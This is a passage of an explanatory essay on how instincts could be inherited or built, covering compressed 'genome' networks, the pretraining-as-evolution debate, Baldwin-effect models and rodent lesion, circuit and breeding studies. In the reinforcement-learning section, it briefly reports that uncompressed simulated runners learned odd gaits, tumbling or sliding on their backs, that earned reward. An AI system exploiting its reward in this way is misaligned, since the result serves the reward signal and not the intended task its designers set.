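If Zador is right, a small set of rules must be able to produce a large network that performs well before it has any experience. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether this is possible with artificial neural networks. The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The large network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 800 hidden units and 10 outputs. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, most of them weights, which are the strengths of connections.

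A much smaller network served as the genome. The researchers gave each neuron in the large network a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network. (They used separate small networks for different layers, but the principle is the same.)

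They describe the goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

Here G is the genome, E₀(G) is the large network's error before any training of its own, and H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, which they approximated by counting the small network's parameters. The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a smaller genome. In practice, they chose the small network's size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

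Training alternated between the two networks:

1. The large network trained for a while on its task, using 10,000 images per round for the digits.
2. The small network trained to reproduce the weights that the large one had just learned.
3. The small network generated a complete new set of weights, which became the large network's starting point for the next round.

They repeated this 500 times. The small network could never reproduce the weights exactly, so only regularities it could encode compactly carried over from one round to the next. For a deeper network, they had to introduce the generated weights gradually, because a randomly initialised genome produced networks that could not be trained.

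With 1,973 parameters in the genome, a 322-fold compression, the generated network classified 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own. With 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, it still classified 79% correctly. An ordinary network starts at 10%, which is chance, and reaches about 98% after full training.

The researchers also shuffled the generated weights, putting the same values in different places. The network's starting score fell to chance, though it then learned much faster than usual. The ability to read digits therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, while some of the help with learning came from their having suitable sizes.

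The genome did not help with a different task. A network that started from the digit genome learned images of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that digits were too simple a task to force the network to learn anything general about images.

Results on harder tasks partly support that explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, a nine-layer network with 92-fold compression began at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. From there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. But this genome did transfer to photographs of house numbers, where it worked as well as copying all the original weights. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the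 data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers, however, made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers seem to hold features useful for many kinds of image, and the late layers seem to hold features specific to the original categories.

The method also worked for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, the network's starting performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, and results in Space Invaders were similar. Compression was only 4.9-fold for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for moving forward, whose network had just 6,092 parameters. The compressed runners performed almost at their final level from the start. They also ran normally, whereas many uncompressed ones learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs. When the researchers raised gravity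 by half, the compressed runners did badly at first but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones.

These experiments show that a genome much smaller than a network can carry a specific skill, but not that rats' genomes work this way. The compression ratios look similar to the shortfall for a rat, but each genome here held only one skill, and a rat's has to provide for all of them. Artificial networks also tend to be larger than they need to be, and the researchers note that other methods can remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss. The researchers also copied each generation's learned weights back into the genome, which real animals cannot do.

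The researchers made this "instinct" by ordinary training, on about five million image presentations over the 500 rounds, and then compressed it. They did not write a rule for recognising a 7. An engineer could train fleeing or nest-building the same way if a suitable training task existed, and could skip the compression because a factory can copy every weight into every machine. Compression might still help, because the behaviour of the runners suggests that a tight limit can remove strange solutions that happen to earn reward.

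Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the connections between modules in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built networks from repeated copies of one module and trained a small generator to wire each copy to the next. The networks had to remember strings of binary digits, for example to report whether the last several contained an odd number of 1s. They solved versions with up to 40 digits, using far fewer trained parameters than networks whose connections the researchers trained directly. When the modules were small, the generated wiring also withstood random damage better. Some generators were slow to start learning, depending on their initial values, and the tasks are very different from animal behaviour. But the result makes it more plausible that a genome could add a module by reusing old wiring instructions with small changes.

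### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Most AI systems don't inherit anything through a bottleneck like the genome. Developers of large language models first pretrain a network to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet, then train it for particular uses. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution". He does not think reinforcement learning could explain how a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so he concludes that evolution must have built the ability in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so he regards imitating internet documents as the practical way to get a network to a useful starting point.

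Patel objected that a pretrained network's weights are in effect a finished brain, which a sperm or an egg does not contain. He said human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to store the state of every synapse. (At 2 bits per base pair, it holds less than one gigabyte.) He therefore thinks evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that "some miraculous compression" must be going on. He added that pretraining gives a network both knowledge and general methods of solving problems, and that the knowledge may hold it back. He would like to remove some of the knowledge and keep the methods.

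Zador had drawn a similar comparison in 2019, when he suggested that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled data. In his account, an artificial network has to learn from its data what an animal partly inherits and partly learns during its life. But he also saw the difficulty Patel raised, which is that engineers who reuse a trained network usually pass on most or all of its weights, while animals pass on only what fits in the genome.

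Byrnes thinks evolution resembles a search over network architectures, learning settings and reward functions, which an engineer chooses before training begins, and he rejects the comparison with pretraining. One critic replied that inherited wiring so strongly restricts what a region of cortex can learn that the effect is much like pretraining. Byrnes answered that a convolutional network and a fully connected one will learn different things from the same data, but nobody would call the choice between them pretraining. The critic accepted that he had been using the word loosely.

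Some of this dispute is about words, but it also affects how someone would build a machine with instincts. If evolution mainly supplies knowledge, then training a network on enough recorded behaviour might provide those instincts. If it mainly supplies architectures and rewards, someone would still have to find those by other means. The digit experiment shows that a small genome can supply knowledge, since the shuffled network could not read digits. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the genome gave the network a good start but did not make it learn faster, which is nearly the reverse of what Patel thinks evolution does. Neither result contradicts Byrnes about the cortex, because he accepts that the genome specifies working circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The disagreement is about which parts of the brain have such circuits, and experiments on artificial networks can't settle that.

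### How learned behaviour can become instinct

The copying step in Shuvaev and colleagues' method resembles Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents learned. Biologists reject that theory, but in 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described how ordinary natural selection could produce a similar effect. An animal with only part of a useful instinct may survive if it can learn the rest. Learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes. If the environment stays the same, selection therefore favours descendants that need to learn less. After many generations the behaviour is innate, although no animal has passed on anything it learned.

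Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the first computer model of this in 1987. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) describes a population of 1,000 individuals with 20 genes each. Each gene set a switch correctly, set it incorrectly, or left it open to trial and error. An individual gained an advantage only if it got all 20 switches right, and the advantage was larger if it needed fewer guesses. Without learning, a random set of genes has about one chance in a million of being correct, and 50 generations allow only 50,000 attempts. With learning, average fitness rose to about 11.6 on a scale from 1 to 20. Inman Harvey later ran the model for 500 generations and found that inherited settings kept replacing the open ones, though random mutation stopped them from replacing all of them.

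In that model, each gene either fixes a switch or leaves it to learning. Turney replaced this choice with a scale. His individuals have to answer 32 yes-or-no questions, and each inherits an answer to every question along with a bias strength between 0 and 1. When the inherited answer conflicts with what the individual has been taught, the bias strength is the probability that it follows the inherited one, so 0 means relying wholly on learning and 1 means relying wholly on instinct. The teaching is occasionally wrong, and a single wrong answer means failure.

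If the inherited answers are all correct, instinct does better than learning because errors in teaching don't affect it. When 1% of lessons are wrong, pure learning has an expected fitness of 0.73, compared with 1.00 for instinct. When 0.1% are wrong, pure learning scores 0.97, so instinct adds little. But a population that relies only on instinct from the beginning almost never finds the correct answers, because there are about 4.3 billion possible combinations and Turney's 1,000 individuals could try only ten million in 10,000 generations.

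When Turney let bias strength evolve, it fell at first and then rose, as Baldwin's account predicts. With 1% of lessons wrong, bias strength settled at about 0.79 and fitness reached 0.92. Starting the population with strong biases delayed the first successful individual from generation 5 to generation 559, because about half of the inherited answers were wrong and the strong biases kept individuals from learning the right ones. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) reports similar harm from a strong, wrong bias in evolved robots, whose built-in reflex to avoid obstacles made them avoid the partner they were meant to approach.

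Turney concludes that learning and instinct are opposite ends of one scale, and that complex animals are rarely at either end. This describes a rat's feeding well, because the rat has a strong bias to link sickness to food but still learns from each meal. The scale fits less well where separate circuits do separate jobs. In Byrnes's model, the detector for looming shapes doesn't learn, and the predictor it trains starts with no useful content. Averaging the two into a single bias strength would hide how they work together.

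Turney got his best results when he controlled the strength of the bias himself, raising it steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 generations and then holding it there. Fitness reached 0.98 at every level of error he tried. An engineer could similarly let a module learn freely, check that its behaviour is reliable, and then freeze it. Turney's schedule worked because the correct answers never changed. Such a schedule would suit escape from a looming shape better than wariness of new food, which the farm rats with a constantly changing food supply did not show.

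## Lesion and circuit experiments on rats and mice

Unlike experiments on artificial networks, surgery can help show which parts of an animal's brain work before it has learned anything. If the cortex is mainly for learning and the instincts are in lower brain regions, a rodent that loses its cortex soon after birth should still grow up to behave like its species, though it should learn less well.

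### Growing up without a cortex

In 1981, Murphy, Hamilton and MacLean destroyed the neocortex of newborn Syrian hamsters. The hamsters developed normally and showed the usual behaviour of their species, including play. In some hamsters they also destroyed the cortex along the midline and the part of the hippocampus beneath it. These hamsters did not develop play, and the mothers cared for their young less well. Byrnes assigns both areas to the Learning Subsystem, so the result counts against a model in which every instinct works without that subsystem. Play and mothering might depend on something a hamster has to learn first, but the experiment doesn't show what that would be.

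The neuroscientists Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw did the most thorough work on rats. They compared rats whose whole cortex was removed in infancy with rats that had the operation as adults, and found that both groups lost about the same abilities. Rats operated on as adults are hard to keep healthy for the first few weeks, whereas those operated on as pups grow into healthy adults.

Rats without a cortex can walk, swim, groom, feed themselves, find their way by landmarks and learn to avoid a source of electric shocks. Males can also mate, which some researchers had doubted because the rats with the largest lesions in an earlier study were not seen to copulate. Whishaw and Kolb concluded in 1985 that circuits below the cortex generate the male's mating movements, while the female regulates his approaches.

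The operated rats control their tongues and jaws poorly, adopt odd postures while grooming and paddle more with their forepaws when they swim. They stop hoarding food, and the females are worse mothers. Normal rats often bury a shock source in sawdust, but the operated rats only avoid it. Whishaw suspected that they still had the urge to bury it but had trouble with the movements. The same could be true of hoarding and mothering, since a rat carries both food and pups in its mouth. A missing behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the surgery removed the instinct for it.

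Rats that lost their cortex in infancy did about as well as rats that lost it as adults. In the adults, the cortex could have spent months training other circuits before it was removed, but in the infants it had almost no time to do so. If rats needed such training to groom or mate, the infant group should have done much worse.

### What happens to play

Play is a good test because the two animals respond to each other from moment to moment. One rat attacks the other's nape, the other defends itself, and often one ends up on its back with its partner standing over it, which researchers call a pin. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and tested them as juveniles. When two of these rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs did, and the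 pins were shorter. But they solicited play as much as normal rats and played about as vigorously. In mixed pairs, the rat without a cortex and the normal rat did not differ in how often they pinned.

Removing only the parietal cortex, which includes areas for touch, reduced pinning by 65%. Strangely, this smaller operation did more harm, which suggests that the number of pins is not a simple measure of the drive to play. Panksepp and colleagues attribute the losses partly to clumsiness and partly to reduced sensation. When they numbed the skin on the front part of the back, normal rats pinned less and rats without a parietal cortex stopped pinning altogether.

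Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, had already found the same 50% drop at 25 to 40 days of age, when rats play most, but they explained it differently. The rats without a cortex attacked and defended as often as normal rats, but they used adult styles of defence, which seldom end in a pin. As the normal rats matured, they came to defend in the same way, and the difference between the groups shrank. On this account, the cortex holds back the adult style for a few weeks, prolonging the close contact of juvenile play. Both explanations could be partly right, and both imply that the urge to play comes from outside the cortex.

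Rats without a cortex most clearly lose the ability to adjust their behavior. According to a 2022 review, *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, they still have their full repertoire of play movements, but rats need the cortex, especially the prefrontal part, to change how they play depending on who the partner is and what the partner does.

### Cutting lower down

These operations largely spare the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up the rest of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. That may be why rats can still learn about shocks and landmarks without a cortex.

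In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren disconnected the brainstem of ten rats from everything above it, including the hypothalamus. These "decerebrate" rats did nothing of their own accord except groom. But if someone pinched their tails or squirted water on their fur, they ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination. They also responded to tastes almost exactly as normal rats do. Ten other rats kept more of their brains, up to the thalamus, but rejected every taste as if it were bitter.

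The brainstem therefore contains working programs for running and climbing, but something higher in the brain has to start them at sensible times. The taste result also shows a general problem with lesion studies. If a rat can do worse with more of its brain intact, the remaining parts must be interfering with each other, so researchers can't determine what a region does just by removing it and seeing which abilities are lost.

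### A cortex that teaches and then steps back

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice with a pause of about 700 milliseconds between presses. The task requires precise timing but no dexterity, and each rat developed its own routine of movements to fill the pause. The researchers then destroyed the rats' motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely involved in movement. The rats still performed their routines as before.

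Other rats lost the motor cortex before training. Bence Ölveczky, who leads the laboratory, told the Harvard Gazette for *Creatures of habit* (2015) that these rats pressed the lever like any other beginner, but their movements remained inconsistent after many months of practice and they never learned the task. He described the motor cortex as a tutor that teaches new tricks to the circuits below it.

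*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) identifies a place where this teaching may happen. The striatum receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum prevented rats from learning the skill but had no effect once they had learned it. Silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. They went back to pressing the lever as any rat does, an ability they had kept throughout the training.

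Some learned skills continue to depend on the cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* describes mice that had learned to reach for a food pellet. When experimenters briefly silenced the cortex with light, the mice could neither start nor complete the reach, and even the steps that needed no dexterity failed. The paper suggests that the lever task requires an animal to learn an interval, while reaching requires it to find an exact position. One of Kawai's rats supports this, because it was unusual both in aiming precisely at the lever and in getting worse after the operation. The methods also differ, since a rat has time to recover from surgery, while sudden silencing gives the rest of the brain no chance to adapt.

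Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement* that the motor cortex stays involved while a mouse is uncertain about what it senses or what its movements will achieve, and quickly disengages once the outcome is predictable. It can disengage partway through what looks like one continuous movement. Long practice can have a similar effect. In mice trained for months on a forelimb task, switching off the motor cortex disrupted the movement in the early and middle stages of training, but not in the late stage.

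A circuit outside the cortex may therefore be producing a behaviour the animal recently learned, so a behaviour that survives the loss of the cortex is not necessarily innate. Animals that lost their cortex as newborns give much better evidence that a behaviour is innate than animals that lost it as adults.

### Counting kinds of cell

If evolution built many specific instincts into the lower brain, that tissue might need more kinds of cell than tissue that learns. Two large atlases of the mouse brain from 2023, which group cells by their active genes, allow a check. Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle sorted about four million cells into roughly 5,300 groups. Fei Chen and colleagues made the other atlas. Asterisk reports that it shows a disproportionate variety of cells in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which Byrnes cites as evidence.

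His model could have failed this test. The number of types also matters for the genomic bottleneck. A genome can't address 200 million neurons one by one, but it can give every neuron of a type the same molecular tag and specify which types connect. If a rat has as many groups as a mouse, a table with one bit for each possible pairing would need:

5,300 × 5,300 = about 28 million bits

That is about 0.5 per cent of what a rat's genome can hold. Tissue with many cell types can therefore inherit quite specific wiring while using little of the genome. A table of this kind would specify much less of the wiring in the cortex, where huge numbers of neurons share a tag.

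Having many cell types is much weaker evidence of having many instincts. The same regions also control breathing, blood pressure, body temperature and hormones, which require specialised cells but involve little behaviour. Analysts also partly choose where to draw the boundaries between types. Yao and colleagues found that the lower parts of the brain have more types, which closely resemble one another, while the upper parts have fewer types that differ more. Some of the extra types might be slight variants that do the same job. The worm *C. elegans* has 118 classes of neuron but is not thought to have 118 instincts.

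A low count also does not show that the cortex starts out empty. Gene activity reveals little about the strengths of individual connections, so a cortex with some useful connection strengths at birth could look the same in these atlases as one with none.

### One circuit, two kinds of father

Paternal behavior shows why counting cells is a risky way to count instincts. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (2020) compares laboratory rats and mice. In each trial, the experimenters watched a father for an hour in an arena with about six scattered pups and some nesting material. They ran 33 trials with 15 rats and 72 with 23 mice. The mouse fathers gathered the pups and looked after them, but the rat fathers did not.

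The difference between mouse and rat fathers begins with dopamine-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus, which fire in a slow rhythm. In mice, the rhythm releases little dopamine, so the hormone prolactin rises. Prolactin activates cells in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, that promote care of the young. Rats have a different rhythm, more dopamine and less prolactin. Changing the rhythm in mice changed the fathers' behaviour, and rat fathers began to care for pups after the researchers injected them with prolactin.

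So a male rat has the machinery for paternal care, but its settings normally keep it off. Some differences between species may therefore come from changing a number in an existing design, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to build instincts. The number of instincts a rat has also becomes even less well defined, because paternal care would be counted if we examined the male's cells but not if we observed his behaviour.

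*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, a 2025 paper from Dulac's laboratory, identifies two groups of neurons that help regulate how much company a mouse seeks. Both are in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus. One is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek others. The other becomes active at reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough contact. The two groups are directly connected to each other, and both are connected to areas involved in reward and emotion. The presence of another mouse doesn't satisfy the need for company unless the mice can touch. Isolation affects some strains more strongly than others.

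The outline of this circuit would be easy to program. A stored value rises during isolation, falls with touch, and changes how rewarding company is. This leaves out how a mouse recognises the right sort of touch and what it should do to get it, though a learner with a suitable reward could learn much of that. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found another hypothalamic circuit, which combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to determine whether it mates. Both circuits depend on touch, one of the few signs of another animal that a fixed detector could pick up without much information about the world.

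### How a shadow makes a mouse run

Researchers have traced one instinct almost completely. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid innate defensive responses of mice to looming visual stimuli*, showed mice an expanding dark disc on a screen overhead, roughly resembling a diving hawk. Mice that had never seen one before froze or ran for shelter. Rats react the same way. According to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*, the response can start within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing.

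The detection starts in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of cell, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming but not to similar kinds of motion. VG3 cells excite two types of cell that send signals to the brain, one signalling the start of an approach and the other its speed. Mice without VG3 cells react less to the shadow, but their other visual behaviour is normal.

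Signals from the retina reach the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Damaging the colliculus impairs the defensive reaction, and artificially stimulating it can produce the reaction. The colliculus also receives signals from the visual cortex. Zhao, Liu and Cang's *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* (2014) found that these signals change how strongly the colliculus responds but not what it responds to. This is close to what Byrnes would expect of an innate detector with a learner attached.

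The decision to run depends on the next connection, from the colliculus to the dorsal periaqueductal gray, which is part of the region where other researchers recorded cells responding to the robot predator in rats. Evans, Stempel and colleagues found in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* that the connection is direct but weak and unreliable, yet mice can't escape without it. Its weakness is useful because it blocks faint or brief signals.

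As a made-up example, suppose a neuron in the periaqueductal gray fires when its excitation reaches 10 units. A single impulse from the colliculus adds 1 unit, which quickly leaks away. But when impulses arrive close together, each has more effect than the one before, so four might add 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, enough to reach 10. Neurons in the colliculus also excite one another, so a convincing threat keeps the burst going. Once the neurons in the periaqueductal gray fire, they start the escape, and their activity also sets how vigorously the mouse runs. Researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, where Tiago Branco's group studies this circuit, think other decisions, such as whether to fight an opponent, could work in the same way.

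Freezing follows a partly separate route. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports on 58 male mice that saw a disc expand three times in three seconds. Some ran and then froze, and others froze immediately. Two groups of cells in the colliculus send signals to different places, one favouring escape and the other freezing. When the researchers shut down one destination, the response favoured by the other dominated. The choice between these two instincts therefore seems to depend partly on competition between circuits, with no need for a separate mechanism to make it.

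A programmer could copy some of this by hand. In *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) varied the size and speed of the disc and found that mice fled when it was 10 to 40 degrees wide and expanding at 57 to 320 degrees per second. Slower expansion tended to make them freeze, and faster expansion tended to make them rear up. For a dark disc on a plain screen, those numbers almost give a complete rule. In a real yard, where branches move overhead and the mouse itself is moving, the retina must process the image extensively before size and speed can be measured cleanly.

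### What experience adds to the escape

Even this reaction needs time and light to develop. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes opened, only one of 12 mice ran from the looming disc and four froze. Running became common at around three weeks. Mice kept in the dark for a week from day 21 ran less and froze more than mice raised in normal light. They saw the disc once in a test at day 28, and by day 35 their escape response had caught up.

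The behaviour still qualifies as an instinct, since mice don't practise escaping from hawks before they first meet one. But Lehrman's objection applies, because the circuit needs ordinary visual experience to develop running as its response, and an experiment that only withheld hawks would not have revealed this.

Vale, Evans and Branco found in 2017 that fleeing mice run to a shelter they remember, and that one visit of less than 20 seconds is enough for them to remember it. When the experimenters changed the arena so that the mice had no shelter, the mice soon switched to freezing. The trigger for these defenses is innate, but the mouse's response depends on what it knows about nearby shelter, which it may have learned only a minute earlier.

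A mouse fleeing to shelter gets its direction partly from the cortex. In 2023, Campagner, Branco and colleagues showed that the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, sends the superior colliculus a signal for the direction of the shelter relative to the mouse's head. When they blocked that pathway, mice still fled from threats but set off in the wrong direction. The mice could still turn and navigate normally in other situations.

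This result fits poorly with the simplest version of Byrnes's model, because a shelter direction is more specific than a prediction of fleeing. The model can probably accommodate it. A direction relative to the head means the same thing whatever pattern of neurons the cortex uses to remember the place, so circuits that use it could evolve. But the result means the connection between the two systems carries directions as well as rewards and alarms.

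The division between innate circuits outside the cortex and learning within it is therefore fairly clear for triggers and drives. Rodents that lose the cortex as newborns can still grow up to play and mate, and the looming detector stays selective regardless of activity in the visual cortex. The division is much less clear for whole behaviours, because learned routines can end up stored outside the cortex and innate escape needs the cortex to guide the animal to shelter. A machine that copied only the pathway from the retina to the periaqueductal gray would therefore flee at the right moment but fail to head for its burrow.

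## Breeding and rearing experiments on unlearned behaviour

Surgery can show which part of a brain produces a behaviour, but not how that part acquired the ability. Breeding and rearing experiments provide more evidence about this. In a breeding experiment, researchers cross two species that behave differently and see how the offspring inherit the difference. In a rearing experiment, also called a deprivation experiment, they raise animals without some experience.

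Crossing animals that behave differently can show whether the difference is inherited, roughly how many stretches of DNA contribute to it, and whether parts of the behaviour are inherited separately. It can't rule out learning, because a gene might affect the behaviour by making an animal practise more. Rearing animals without a particular experience rules out only that experience as a source of the behaviour.

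Raising animals in the same conditions is also a useful way to check whether a behavioural difference is inherited before looking for the genes behind it. Deer mice on islands and on the mainland differ in aggression, but Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) report in *Behavioral genetics and genomics* that when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in one laboratory, they found no inherited component to the difference.

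### Crossing two kinds of burrower

Burrowing in deer mice passed this check. The oldfield mouse of the southeastern United States digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in at the front, the mouse can break out at the back. Its sister species, the common deer mouse, digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Young oldfield mice start digging at 19 days old, before weaning, and their burrows are small but have the full adult shape. Common deer mice don't start until day 27.

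In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) put each mouse alone for about two days in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of hard-packed sand, then made a foam cast of its burrow. They tested every mouse three times. None of the mice had encountered sand before, yet each species dug its own kind of burrow.

The researchers then crossed the species. All 13 hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of their oldfield parent. Next the researchers bred the hybrids with common deer mice, which produced 272 offspring. At any given place in the genome, each of these offspring had an even chance of carrying an oldfield copy. If a single place determined whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel, about half of them should have dug one, and 46% did. If a mouse needed oldfield copies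 at three places to dig a full-length entrance tunnel, the expected share would be:

½ × ½ × ½ = 1 in 8

The actual number was 36 out of 272, or close to one in eight. The other mice dug tunnels of every length in between. Tunnel length and the presence of an escape tunnel were only weakly related, so some mice dug long burrows without an escape tunnel and others dug short burrows with one.

Genetic markers gave a similar result. Three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and an oldfield copy of each added about 3 cm. A fourth region affected the escape tunnel, and all four were on different chromosomes.

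The three length regions explained only about 15% of the variation in tunnel length. Weber and colleagues estimated that genes account for about 24% of that variation, so the three regions may cover more than half of the genetic part. The escape-tunnel region explained 6% of the variation in escape-tunnel digging, and mice with an oldfield copy were 30% more likely to dig one. A study of 272 mice could easily miss regions with small effects, and Hoekstra and Robinson say later work points to some of these.

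### Why four regions don't make burrowing simple

A burrowing instinct may take many more than four genes, because each region can contain many genes and a cross can only detect places where the two species differ. Common deer mice already have the digging movements, the urge to use them and some way of deciding when to stop. If both species have the same genes for these things, no cross between them will reveal those genes. Similarly, a programmer can't work out how long a program is from the number of lines that differ between two versions of it.

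In a follow-up experiment, *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) bred one region of oldfield mouse DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome, into mice that were otherwise common deer mice. Mice with one copy of the region dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The researchers then filmed mice digging in a transparent tube and catalogued six digging movements, all of which both species used.

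Oldfield mice started digging sooner than common deer mice and dug for longer. A powerful backward kick with both hind legs made up 30% of their digging movements, compared with less than 3% for common deer mice. The transplanted region had no detectable effect on how soon or how long the mice dug, but it raised the share of kicks from about 4% to 8%. So evolution seems to have lengthened the burrow partly by strengthening the urge to dig and partly by making an existing movement more frequent.

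Rats may have changed similarly under domestication. The wild-type rats that Stryjek and colleagues studied dug faster than the Wistar rats, but both groups broke up the soil with their teeth and pushed it back with their paws.

For someone building a machine, this means that a working digging program might need only a few changed settings to produce another species' burrow, but it doesn't help much with writing the first program. Wild oldfield mice dig burrows of about the same length in every soil but make them shallower where the soil is silty and compact, so whatever they inherit must let them adjust to the soil rather than specify a fixed shape.

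### Maps in the brains of rat pups

The best evidence about what rats have before they learn comes from the cells that track their location. Besides the place cells that Zador cites, rats have head-direction cells, which fire when the head points a particular way; border cells, which fire near walls and edges; and grid cells, which fire at points in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2010, Rosamund Langston and colleagues recorded from rat pups on their first trips into the open, as did Wills, Cacucci and colleagues in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*. Discover's *Yes We Kant* called it reassuring that two independent groups found the same thing.

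Head-direction cells develop first in rat pups. On day 15 or 16 after birth, when pups have barely begun to explore, these cells already behave as they do in adults, according to the review *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*. Place cells are present at day 16, but most are less precise and less stable than in adults, and they may not mature fully until about day 45. Stable grid cells appear suddenly at around day 20. Sugar and Witter (2016), in *Postnatal development of retrosplenial projections to the parahippocampal region of the rat*, report that border cells appear at about day 16 and the earliest head-direction cells at day 11, before the eyes open.

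Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, found that from day 16 even immature place cells form a new map in a new place and bring back the old map in a familiar one. Pups take a little longer to show that they can navigate. No study in the review found pups learning the location of a platform hidden underwater in a pool before day 19, and they did not perform like adults until about day 42.

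According to the review, pups that had spent more time in the recording box did not have better head-direction or place cells, which is a reason to doubt that rapid learning produced their maps.

Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, tested the role of experience more directly. They raised ten rats for two to three months inside opaque spheres, which have no corners or upright walls to use as landmarks. Nine other rats grew up in opaque cubes and five in large cages full of objects. They then put all the rats in an open square box. On the first day, 2 of 31 cells (6.5%) from the sphere-raised rats met the standard for a grid cell, compared with about 15% in each of the other groups. By day seven, 6 of 28 cells (21%) from the sphere-raised rats met it. The samples of cells are small, but the results suggest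 that months without corners or upright walls delayed the grid pattern by only a few days.

The order in which the cells appear is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can produce much of the same order by learning. *From movement to cognitive maps*, from the London doctoral programme LIDo, describes a network that received a stream of views and signals about its own speed and turning, and had to predict the next view. It was given no information about its location, but it developed head-direction cells and then place cells, as rat pups do.

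That network had a moving body and visual input. A ten-day-old rat's eyes and ears are still closed, and it cannot yet walk properly. In an adult rat, the combined activity of many grid cells moves around a doughnut-shaped set of possible states, because the grid pattern repeats in two directions. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) report in the preprint *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* that this structure is already present at day 10, and a simpler ring for head direction at day 9. After the pups began exploring, these maps gradually lined up with landmarks.

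This is awkward for Byrnes's view that the whole cortex, including this part, learns from scratch. He could reply that a map with no places on it is part of the learner's design, like the structure of a convolutional network, rather than knowledge about the world. Either way, a rat does not have to learn that space has two dimensions and that headings go round in a circle, which gives it a considerable head start when it leaves the nest.

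### Instincts that steer learning

Instincts can also determine what an animal learns from the same events. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. Some of the rats then received electric shocks, while others became ill from X-rays or a mild poison. The researchers later tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank unflavoured water that came with the flash and click. The rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

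Each rat had met all the cues together, so a learner with no bias should have come to avoid all of them. These rats were adults, and might have learned from experience that bad food makes them ill and that sudden pain comes from outside. But in 1982 Grant Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar division in one-day-old rats, which had had very little time to learn this. The pups linked illness with a taste and shock with the texture of the floor.

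This kind of bias is a prior, and it is easy to build. An engineer could set the learning rate high between taste and illness and low between flashes and illness. Knowing which pairs to favour is harder, since the same bias would make a rat slow to learn about a poison signalled by a click.

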